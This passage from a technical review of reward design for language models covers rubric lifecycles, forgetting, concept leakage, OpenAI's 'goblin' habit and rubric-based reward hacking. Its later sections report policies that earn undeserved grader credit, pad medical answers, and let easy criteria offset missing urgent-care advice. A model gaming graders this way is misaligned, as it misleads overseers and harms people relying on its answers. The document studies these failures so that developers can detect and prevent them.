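A safer option is to stop using a criterion but keep checking it. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, do this in RuHarness, a system that improves an AI agent by editing its harness, the surrounding software that provides instructions, tools and memory. The agent's language model is not retrained. The criteria guide the edits to the harness and are not used as a training reward.

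In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and a language model turns recurring failures into criteria, such as "run a script before relying on it". A judge then marks whether each attempt satisfies or violates each criterion, or whether the criterion doesn't apply. The judge isn't shown whether the attempt succeeded. The system rejects a new criterion if it rarely applies, if no failed attempt violates it, or if nearly every attempt violates it.

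The remaining criteria start on probation. Their progress depends partly on predictive validity:

$$P = \Pr(\text{fail} \mid \text{violated}) - \Pr(\text{fail} \mid \text{applicable})$$

Suppose a criterion applies to 40 attempts, 20 of which fail. If ten attempts violate it and eight of those fail, $P$ is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. A violation therefore predicts failure, and the criterion becomes active.

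| Current state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | $P$ is above 0 | Active |
| Probation | No violations for four rounds | Retired |
| Active | Violation rate below 5% for three rounds, or a sustained rise in "not applicable" marks | Dormant |
| Active | $P$ below 0.10 for three rounds | Retired |
| Dormant | Violation rate reaches 15% | Active |
| Dormant | Four rounds without revival | Retired |

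Only active criteria can guide changes, and the system picks the ten most useful of them. Retirement is permanent, so if a failure returns after its criterion has retired, the system has to discover it again. A dormant criterion also stays dormant even if its violation rate rises to 10%, which would be far too high a rate for dangerous medical advice.

The reliance on $P$ creates a further problem for using this lifecycle in a reward. An agent can complete a task while exposing someone's private data, so privacy violations may not predict failure at all. A privacy criterion would then never become active, or would soon retire, however much people cared about it. Such criteria need a rule that exempts them from retirement. Developers could still save effort by checking them on a sample of responses. If 2% of responses violate a criterion, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least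 one violation.

Chen, Yan and colleagues tested RuHarness in five areas, including software engineering and mathematics. The table shows average success on tasks the system had not used to improve the agent, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the language model.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 44.2 |
| Best competing method | 49.2 |
| RuHarness | 53.7 |
| RuHarness with no criteria | 45.8 |
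| RuHarness with its first set of criteria fixed | 44.4 |
| RuHarness using the whole ranked list instead of the top ten | 49.0 |

An outdated list of criteria did slightly worse than no list, which is good evidence for updating criteria. However, freezing the list removes discovery, dormancy, retirement and revival all at once. No version removed only revival, so the benefit of letting old criteria return is untested. The test sets were also small, with 36 to 100 tasks per area, although RuHarness kept its lead when the researchers repeated two of the experiments with three random seeds.

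### When the policy forgets

A policy can lose an old behaviour while it trains on something else, even if the reward still covers that behaviour. For example, a criterion about safe doses has no influence during a month of training on video scripts, because no response mentions a dose. That training could still change whether the policy gives safe doses.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on one new task each (mathematics, science questions or tool use) and trained a robot policy to pick up a can. They tried dozens of training settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Models trained with supervised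 fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their old skills.

The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Suppose a model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, and both A and B are correct. Rewarding correct answers moves C's share to A and B in proportion to their original probabilities, which gives A 83% and B 17%. If the example answers all happen to be B, supervised fine-tuning pushes B towards 100%. At that point both models would always be correct, but their KL divergence from the original, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved, would be 0.51 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after supervised fine-tuning.

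Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% with language models. When they chose example answers in the small experiment that kept the divergence as low as possible, supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The size of the change therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

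In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues used a harder test. They trained Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter version. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is their method.

| Training method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Drop |
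|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |

These averages understate the forgetting because they include the last task, which no later training could make the model forget. Over the first four tasks, the average drop was about 14 points for GRPO and 28 for supervised fine-tuning.

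### Reconciling the two results

Despite the title of the second paper, both studies find that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. They reach different conclusions about whether the remaining loss is small enough to ignore, possibly because their settings differ. A loss that is hard to see after one new task can accumulate over five. Luo and colleagues also chose recent tasks on which the model initially did poorly, and newly learned skills may be more fragile than those from its original training. Fragility cannot be the whole explanation, though, because GRPO also lowered the model's average on 11 general benchmarks from 59.5 to 53.1.

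The studies also differ on where to measure the change in the policy. Luo and colleagues argue that it should be measured on prompts from the old task, and prove that

$$|\eta_{\text{before}} - \eta_{\text{after}}| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $\eta$ is the average reward on the old task before and after the new training, $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum response length and $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token on old prompts. Divergence on new prompts is a good substitute only if the two sets of prompts are similar. A policy could change little on video scripts and a lot on insulin.

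They conclude that GRPO's usual KL penalty, which uses new prompts, does not reliably help. Their figures are slightly more favorable to the penalty, which reduced the drop in both the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter models. But both models also learned less, and only the larger one finished with a higher score. These results do not directly test the earlier finding, because Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and used divergence to predict forgetting.

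An experiment could settle the disagreement by training the same model on the same sequence of tasks with each algorithm, comparing the algorithms at equal accuracy on each new task, and measuring divergence on old and new prompts after every stage. If divergence on new prompts predicted forgetting only when the tasks were similar, each paper would be right in the setting it studied.

Neither study added a feature to an existing reward. Forgetting may be easier to prevent in that case, because developers can keep old prompts in the training mix, where the reward will correct the policy whenever it starts to neglect an old concern. The policy is most likely to forget concerns whose prompts developers no longer include.

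Keeping a few old examples can prevent much of the forgetting. *COPR* (2024), an early method for learning preferences in sequence, trained a language model on helpful and harmless answers, then summaries, then positive film reviews. It kept 5% of the earlier data and penalised the policy for moving away from its earlier targets on those examples, increasing the penalty when the policy drifted too far. The average score was 0.774 with this constraint, 0.700 without it, and about 0.786 when retraining on all the data each time. With 1% of the old data, *COPR* still scored 0.764.

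CPO keeps no old data. After each task, it identifies the weights that changed most and penalises later changes to them. When Luo and colleagues protected the same number of randomly chosen weights instead, final accuracy fell from 67.3% to 56.2%, almost the same as with GSPO alone. The choice of weights therefore matters, but a developer cannot tell which concern a protected weight relates to, so someone has to ask the policy about insulin to find out whether it still gives safe doses.

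## Inspecting and repairing a reward made of parts

Unlike a monolithic reward model, a rubric lists its criteria separately, so when a policy misbehaves, a developer can in principle find the criterion responsible and fix it. Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for "correct", 3 for "concise" and 2 for "warm tone", and the policy begins to flatter its users. The developer could trace the flattery to "warm tone" and rewrite that criterion without changing the others.

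The developer may misjudge what behaviour a set of weights will produce. The "warm tone" feature may measure something besides warmth, and the policy may keep flattering people after the criterion has changed.

Developers were building language reward models around named parts in 2024. ArmoRM predicted 19 ratings of a response, such as correctness and verbosity, and a small network chose their weights for each prompt. OpenAI's rule-based rewards had a language model check whether short statements about a response were true, such as that it was judgemental, and added the result to the score from an ordinary reward model. Both kept an opaque component, since a single network produced all of ArmoRM's ratings, and OpenAI's rules covered only safety, which left the ordinary reward model to score everything else.

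Later hybrids have the same limitation. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) combine a language model that processes the text with four named features: length, toxicity, refusal, and similarity to the prompt. This raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But the language model can still detect a response's length from the text, so setting the weight on the length feature to zero would not make the reward independent of length.

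### Predicting behaviour from a reward

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested ways to measure whether a person and an AI agent share a reward, and found two separate components: whether they agree on the features and weights, and whether they would behave the same way.

An agent may not concentrate on the part of its reward that is worth the most points. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a Pac-Man agent that earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for eating a ghost. The agent concentrated on normal pills, although they earned the fewest points, because the maze contains so many of them. The researchers watched each of their agents play several full games to establish what it preferred.

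They then asked other people to work out the agents' priorities, 127 for a driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. Some saw short videos, and others saw still images with bars that showed how much future reward the agent expected from each component. The bars significantly improved people's answers in both games, but small differences in priority remained hard to identify. The table shows how often people correctly identified that one agent preferred speeding up (8 points) to changing lanes (5 points), and that another slightly preferred ghosts to normal pills.

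| What people saw | Speeding up over changing lanes | Ghosts over pills |
|---|---|---|
| Bars, at important moments | 55% | 31% |
| Bars, at random moments | 44% | 20% |
| Videos of important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Videos of random moments | 18% | 12% |

People could also answer that the agent was indifferent, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In the driving game, the bars made people more accurate but no more confident, which suggests that confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a reward. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the test suited the bars unusually well, because it asked about the same components that the bars displayed.

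Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, also asked people to predict an agent's next move. Each of 124 people without AI training saw a simple strategy game with reward bars, maps of the agent's attention, both, or neither. Only people who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. But seeing both was disproportionately tiring, and in some situations that group made the worst predictions.

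The bars helped some people find a fault. The agent expected large penalties for damaging its own side, although it attacked it only when it had no alternative. Eight of the 124 participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. About half of the participants saw the bars, so most of the people who saw them missed the fault.

A reward becomes harder to inspect as it gains features. In experiments reported in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), people found rewards with more features more tiring and understood them less well. Showing people the reward directly worked at every level of complexity, but seeing all the information increased their workload. Summaries that grouped features were the next best option and reduced the workload for complex rewards.

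In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) measured what people lose when they see only a summary of a reward. They assigned a reward to each square of a 5 × 5 grid, then showed people a map that merged the squares into one to eight groups. A map's distortion is the average squared error from guessing each square's reward from its group. If a group contains only two squares, worth 1 and 0, the best guess for both is 0.5 and the group's average squared error is 0.25.

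After exclusions, 45 people ranked features by importance and drew the best path they could. Higher distortion was associated with worse rankings (correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 on two kinds of grid) and worse paths (−0.68 and −0.63). More detailed maps were associated with more work, but this correlation was significant on only one of the grids. In a second experiment, where the reward depended on colour, less distorted summaries were again associated with better rankings, but not with significantly better paths. People could therefore learn which features mattered without being able to use that knowledge to draw better paths, perhaps because the colour displays were more complicated.

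### Working backwards from bad behaviour

An overseer usually starts by observing behaviour and has to work out which feature is responsible. In the robot study by Merker and colleagues, people who watched the robot perform the task often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn. When the robot named the feature, they overwhelmingly reported focusing on it in their next demonstrations.

The improvement in the reward depended heavily on how the robot used those demonstrations. After the robot named a feature, it assumed that people had attended to that feature, and it interpreted their movements accordingly. When Merker and colleagues applied the same assumption to every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

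*Asking Smarter Questions* describes a follow-up in which 12 people compared pairs of motions instead of demonstrating new ones. Naming the uncertain feature significantly improved the learned reward and reduced the workload, but one participant was unsure how much to prioritise that feature over the others. In simulations where people judged only the named feature, the robot quickly learned about it. If it was the only uncertain feature, the robot's performance then declined with more answers. The answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others, so someone repairing one weight still has to consider the whole reward.

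### Features that measure more than their names

Even a developer who has found the right name on the list may be wrong about what it measures. Laguna and colleagues warned of this problem, concept leakage, in their reward model with ten named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, as

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ is the model's representation of it, and $Y$ is the final label, such as which response a person preferred. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if the model's representation of it gives more information about the final label than its true value does.

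*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates the cause with a model that must tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two concepts, such as "is a 3" and "is a 4". For any other digit, both true answers are "no", which leaves four odd and four even possibilities. But a model that outputs probabilities might give a 7 a 2% chance of being a 3 and an 8 a 5% chance. The next stage can learn to use such differences to identify odd digits, although neither concept is supposed to describe a 7 or an 8.

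Laguna and colleagues gave the example of a readability score that also tracks correctness. If "correct" has weight 6, "readable" has weight 3, and the readability score rises by 0.4 whenever a response is correct, then being correct adds $6 + 3 \times 0.4 = 7.2$ points to the reward. Removing "readable" would cut that gain by a sixth.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly make the model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an image classifier whose concept "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the classifier predict that a person was male.

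The amount of leakage varies a lot between designs. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four image models, each trained once. In the table, the first score measures extra information about the final label, and the second measures extra information about other concepts. A score of zero means no leakage.

| Design | About the label | About other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
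| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The concepts in the last row leak almost nothing because that model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. The concepts are therefore a poor explanation of the prediction, even though the row looks best. An overseer needs to know both that the features mean what their names suggest and that the score depends on them.

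*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that would also suit reward models. The researchers retrain a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about them. If the retrained model still predicts the final label well, information must be leaking through some other way. Their own design showed no sign of leakage, but an existing one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final layer could use continuous concept values.

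These measurements come from image classifiers, so they don't show how much reward models leak. A grader that gives only yes-or-no marks can pass on less hidden information, but its mistakes can have the same effect. For example, if it tends to accept wrong answers that sound confident, its "correct" mark partly measures how confident an answer sounds.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increased use of words like "goblin" to one reward signal. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

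A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4, concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional playful personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were nearly 80 times as common per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

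Having a separate Nerdy signal made this diagnosis much easier. After the GPT-4o incident, by contrast, OpenAI could only say that several changes might have contributed. But the investigators could not have found the problem from the Nerdy signal's purpose alone, because encouraging a playful style has no obvious connection to goblins. They needed examples of the behaviour, and its concentration in one personality gave them a strong clue about where to look.

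The repair was harder. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions.

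The habit had spread in two ways. First, OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Second, developers can reuse a model's responses as examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

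A modular reward therefore does not produce a modular policy. The reward had a separate component for the Nerdy personality, but the policy used the same network for every personality. Removing a reward also doesn't train a policy to drop the habit it encouraged. Once mentioning goblins is no longer rewarded, responses with and without them score the same, all else being equal, so GRPO doesn't favour either. A penalty for drifting from the starting model could preserve the habit if that model already had it. Developers may need to penalise the behaviour for a while or clean the data, as well as correcting the original reward.

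### Testing one component at a time

OpenAI's account includes no training run that differed only in the Nerdy reward, so it cannot show how much of the habit that reward caused. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for programming. The researchers trained pairs of models on the same tasks with the same computing budget, changing only the tests that determined the reward. One set of tests let some faulty programs pass, and the other was stricter. They repeated the comparison with five random seeds in each of three model families.

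The weaker tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, with no measured change in ability on other tasks. Before training, the researchers had audited the tests using 16 programs per task from the untrained model. The audit scores correlated at 0.80 with where undeserved rewards later appeared. In one model family, the researchers checked all 2,821 programs that had received such rewards, and about half were actually wrong.

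Such an audit takes much less compute than training a second model, but it can only detect faults that the untrained model already exploits. The audit worked here because training seemed mostly to select programs the model could already write. It would be less useful for catching behavior that develops during training.

For those habits, developers can search saved copies of the policy to find when each one began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI agent first samples copies from across the whole training run, then narrows down the interval in which a suspicious pattern appeared. If a habit never disappears once it starts, halving the interval each time would locate its onset among 1,000 copies in about ten checks. Knowing the onset helps developers identify which change to the reward or data came just before it.

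The agent succeeded in three of the four cases described. In the fourth, it confidently flagged a problem but got the starting point wrong. The successes mainly involved telltale words, structures or templates. Mentions of goblins would be easy to find this way, but a gradual increase in misleading medical advice might not be.

### Explaining a monolithic reward afterwards

Developers can also keep a monolithic reward model and try to explain its scores. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, look for a simpler reward that ranks all policies in the same order. For each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, they replace the reward $r$ with

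$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose a robot starts two steps from its goal and earns 1 point on arrival. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal, the rewards for the two steps change from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2. A detour gains and loses points along the way, but the extra terms still add up to 2 on every route to the goal, so the ranking of routes stays the same. Jenner and Gleave run this process in reverse, searching for a $\Phi$ that makes most rewards close to zero or makes them vary smoothly.

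This method recovered simple rewards from complicated versions that the researchers had built by hand. It worked less well on rewards learned from preferences. In a 10 × 10 grid, those rewards remained noisy and hard to understand, probably because they contained real errors that switching to an equivalent reward could not remove. The method also helps little with most language reward models. They score only a finished response, so the transformation just adds the same amount to every score for a prompt.

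Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain a reward model's preference between two responses by rewriting them and checking whether the preference changes. GPT-4o rewrites the preferred response to be worse on one of 15 attributes, such as clarity or harmlessness, and the rejected one to be better. In their example about school exams, vaguer advice lowered the score but did not change the preference, whereas encouraging cheating changed it. Repeating this over many comparisons shows which attributes the model is most sensitive to.

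Like any other vocabulary, a list of 15 attributes will not reveal a preference that nobody thought to include, such as a fondness for goblins. Sparse autoencoders can find unlisted preferences. Researchers who trained them on an open 7-billion-parameter preference model found that it gave lower scores to responses with web addresses, and that adding "Thank you" and "No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. Removing the relevant features narrowed these score differences but often did not eliminate them.

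The table compares these methods with a rubric.

| Method | Main cost | Faithfulness to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric with fixed weights | Grading every response on every criterion during training | Exact for the sum, but doesn't explain the grades |
| Simplified equivalent reward | Fitting one extra function | Keeps the ranking of policies, but may still be unreadable |
| Contrastive rewriting | 30 rewritten responses per comparison | Uses the model's real scores, but a rewrite may change several attributes |
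| Sparse autoencoder | Training a dictionary and interpreting its features | Partial, because the features don't account for the whole score |

Explaining a monolithic model can take far less computation than using a rubric. Scoring 100,000 responses on ten criteria during a training run takes a million grader judgements. Applying contrastive rewriting to 150 comparisons takes 4,500 rewritten responses, and developers need to do it only when they have a reason to investigate.

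The explanation doesn't include a weight that a developer could change, though. To repair a reward model's preference for unsafe answers, Movva and colleagues corrected the data and retrained the model. With a rubric, a developer could edit the criterion directly. The policy would still need more training in either case.

Developers can also apply contrastive rewriting to a modular reward. Jiang and colleagues point out that splitting a reward into attributes doesn't explain why a model gave each attribute its score. To test whether correctness leaks into the "readable" score, a developer could introduce a factual error into a correct response without changing the style and see whether that score falls.

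## Modular and monolithic rewards under optimisation

Named features make a reward easier to inspect and should, in theory, make it less exploitable, but a policy can still exploit it. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to compression, where a simple score gives the same value to responses that people would judge differently, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. A reward with more separate parts should make fewer of these mistakes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that single scores must fail in theory, citing a result that for any finite and fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward that the set completely fails to capture. But the result applies equally to a rubric that never changes, because that is also a finite and fixed set of criteria.

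The late drop in quality that Yang and colleagues saw without Rubric Dropout follows a pattern that researchers had already found with learned reward models.

### Credit that responses did not earn

One way to exploit a rubric is to exploit its grader. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses. The exploitation rate is the share of newly awarded credit that all three reject:

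$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training grader gives credit now but did not at the previous check, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. If the grader newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the credit for the one with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

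| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The weak grader looked much better before training. On the original model's medical responses, it agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, compared with 92% for the strong grader. During training, it gave about seven times as many incorrect credits, because training reinforces responses that the grader wrongly accepts. The exploitation rate in medicine also rose by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

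The damage also showed up on HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6%.

The rates for the strong grader are less certain because it matched human experts' marks about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credit that the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved.

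Graders gave credit incorrectly in three ways. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion (36% of these cases), treated something unstated as stated (35%), or accepted a related point in place of the required one (29%). These proportions barely changed during training or between graders.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a grader's credit depends on the response containing the required content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, a rubric required the policy to ask where a patient lived. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met.

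For each criterion, the method has the grader give the response separate scores for satisfying the criterion, containing the required content and supporting its claims. The lowest of the three scores becomes the grade for that criterion. The method also rewords vague criteria during training and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails.

On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points across three models. Its lead over the best of the other training algorithms that used a fixed rubric was only 0.2 to 1.8 points, based on a single run of each. Removing the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on hard HealthBench questions and 2.6 points on a dental imaging test, so the checks probably help somewhat.

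A written rubric does provide one useful warning sign. The Scale AI researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Across four training runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Developers could therefore use it to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel, although it measures progress only towards what the rubric lists.

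### Correct grades on an incomplete rubric

A policy can also score well on a rubric but give worse answers, even when the grades are mostly right. The Scale AI researchers asked the panel to compare the original medical model with the one trained using the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a 1 to 7 scale.

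| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This failure comes from the rubrics' criteria. About 90% of the weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a particular fact or a safety disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding faults. The rubrics therefore covered completeness in detail but barely covered padding or imprecise claims. A more accurate grader would not fix this, because it cannot deduct points for faults that no criterion mentions.

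As a result, the weighted share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses became nearly three times as long and contained more incorrect claims. The weights probably contributed too, because the criteria that required correct statements carried only 3.6% of the total weight.

The judges who worked without the rubric still had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's style. The study also used only one training run per setting and did not test whether adding criteria for the neglected qualities would reverse the result.

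*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt at such a repair. In early experiments, policies trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a maximum-weight criterion to every checklist that required a direct response without excessive or off-topic material.

### Easy points that offset a critical failure

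*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the rule for combining criteria also causes much of the damage. Some rules let easy criteria make up for a failed critical one, which is called compensation. In the earlier example, points for warmth and brevity outweighed a wrong answer.

Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a very young baby. Response C says to get urgent care and explains why. Response D explains why fever is serious at this age and adds tips on fluids and clothing, but never says to get care.

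| Criterion | Weight | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get urgent care | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains why fever is serious at this age | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions fluids | 2 | No | Yes |
| Mentions light clothing | 2 | No | Yes |
| Weighted sum | 9 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

D wins, although it leaves out the advice that matters most. The proposed remedy, ProRubric, puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them:

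$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. If the first two criteria form one group and the last two another, C still scores 5/9, but D falls to 4/9. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care.

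Grouping changes what the policy gains from each criterion. Under the weighted sum, learning to explain the danger always adds 2/9, or 0.22 points. With grouping, the explanation earns nothing without the recommendation of urgent care, so the gain depends on how often the policy makes that recommendation. If the policy recommends urgent care 20% of the time, learning to explain the danger adds $5/9 \times 0.2 = 0.11$ points. At 80%, it adds 0.44.

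Compensation can still occur between groups. If the rubric gains a third group with weight 2, and only D earns it, D wins again by 6/11 to 5/11.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. Appropriateness is its score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were held out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Trained models' scores are averages over three runs.

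| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while limiting response length recovered almost none. This is good evidence that how developers combine criteria matters independently of the criteria themselves. The result fits less well with Lv and colleagues' finding that strict gating did worse than a plain sum. Their method combined separate grades, whereas ProRubric's judge reads each group as a whole, which may make it less sensitive to a single mistaken grade.

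Every model in the table trained with reinforcement learning still scored well below the original on appropriateness. Supervised fine-tuning on example medical answers gave a much higher score, 66.3, but lowered scores on medical and science exams. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

Developers can check for compensation before training by editing answers and scoring them again. In medicine, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. With ProRubric, the first edit raised the reward by 2.2 and the second lowered it by 2.2. If these effects add up, a policy could still replace its key advice with an item's name without lowering its reward.

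If a criterion has two requirements, graders may wrongly give full credit to a response that meets only one. Splitting the criterion would prevent this, but it would also create another easy point that could compensate for a serious failure.

Other researchers change the training algorithm instead of the rubric. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that when GRPO adds several rewards together, it tends to optimise those whose scores vary most and ignore the rest. In a translation task, for example, it favoured readability over consistency with the original text. The paper proposes rescaling each reward so that all have equal influence. *RVPO* (2026) adds a penalty for uneven scores across criteria, so a policy gains less by excelling on some while neglecting others. With up to 17 criteria and five runs per model size, the penalty improved average HealthBench scores and reduced the decline late in training.

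### Introducing criteria one at a time

Developers can also change the target before the policy exploits it too heavily. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write stories by rewarding a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Scores on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

The method starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria each older one gets 12.5%. It also replaces absolute scores with pairwise comparisons, in which a frozen copy of the original model picks the better of two responses on each criterion.

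The table separates the effects of these changes. The fiction column shows how often the trained model beat the original. The health columns show the improvement over the original on HealthBench and on a subset of it whose criteria several medical professionals validated.

| Training reward | Fiction wins | HealthBench gain | Gain on validated subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
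| All criteria at once, pairwise | 69.6% | – | – |
| One at a time, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| One at a time, pairwise | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

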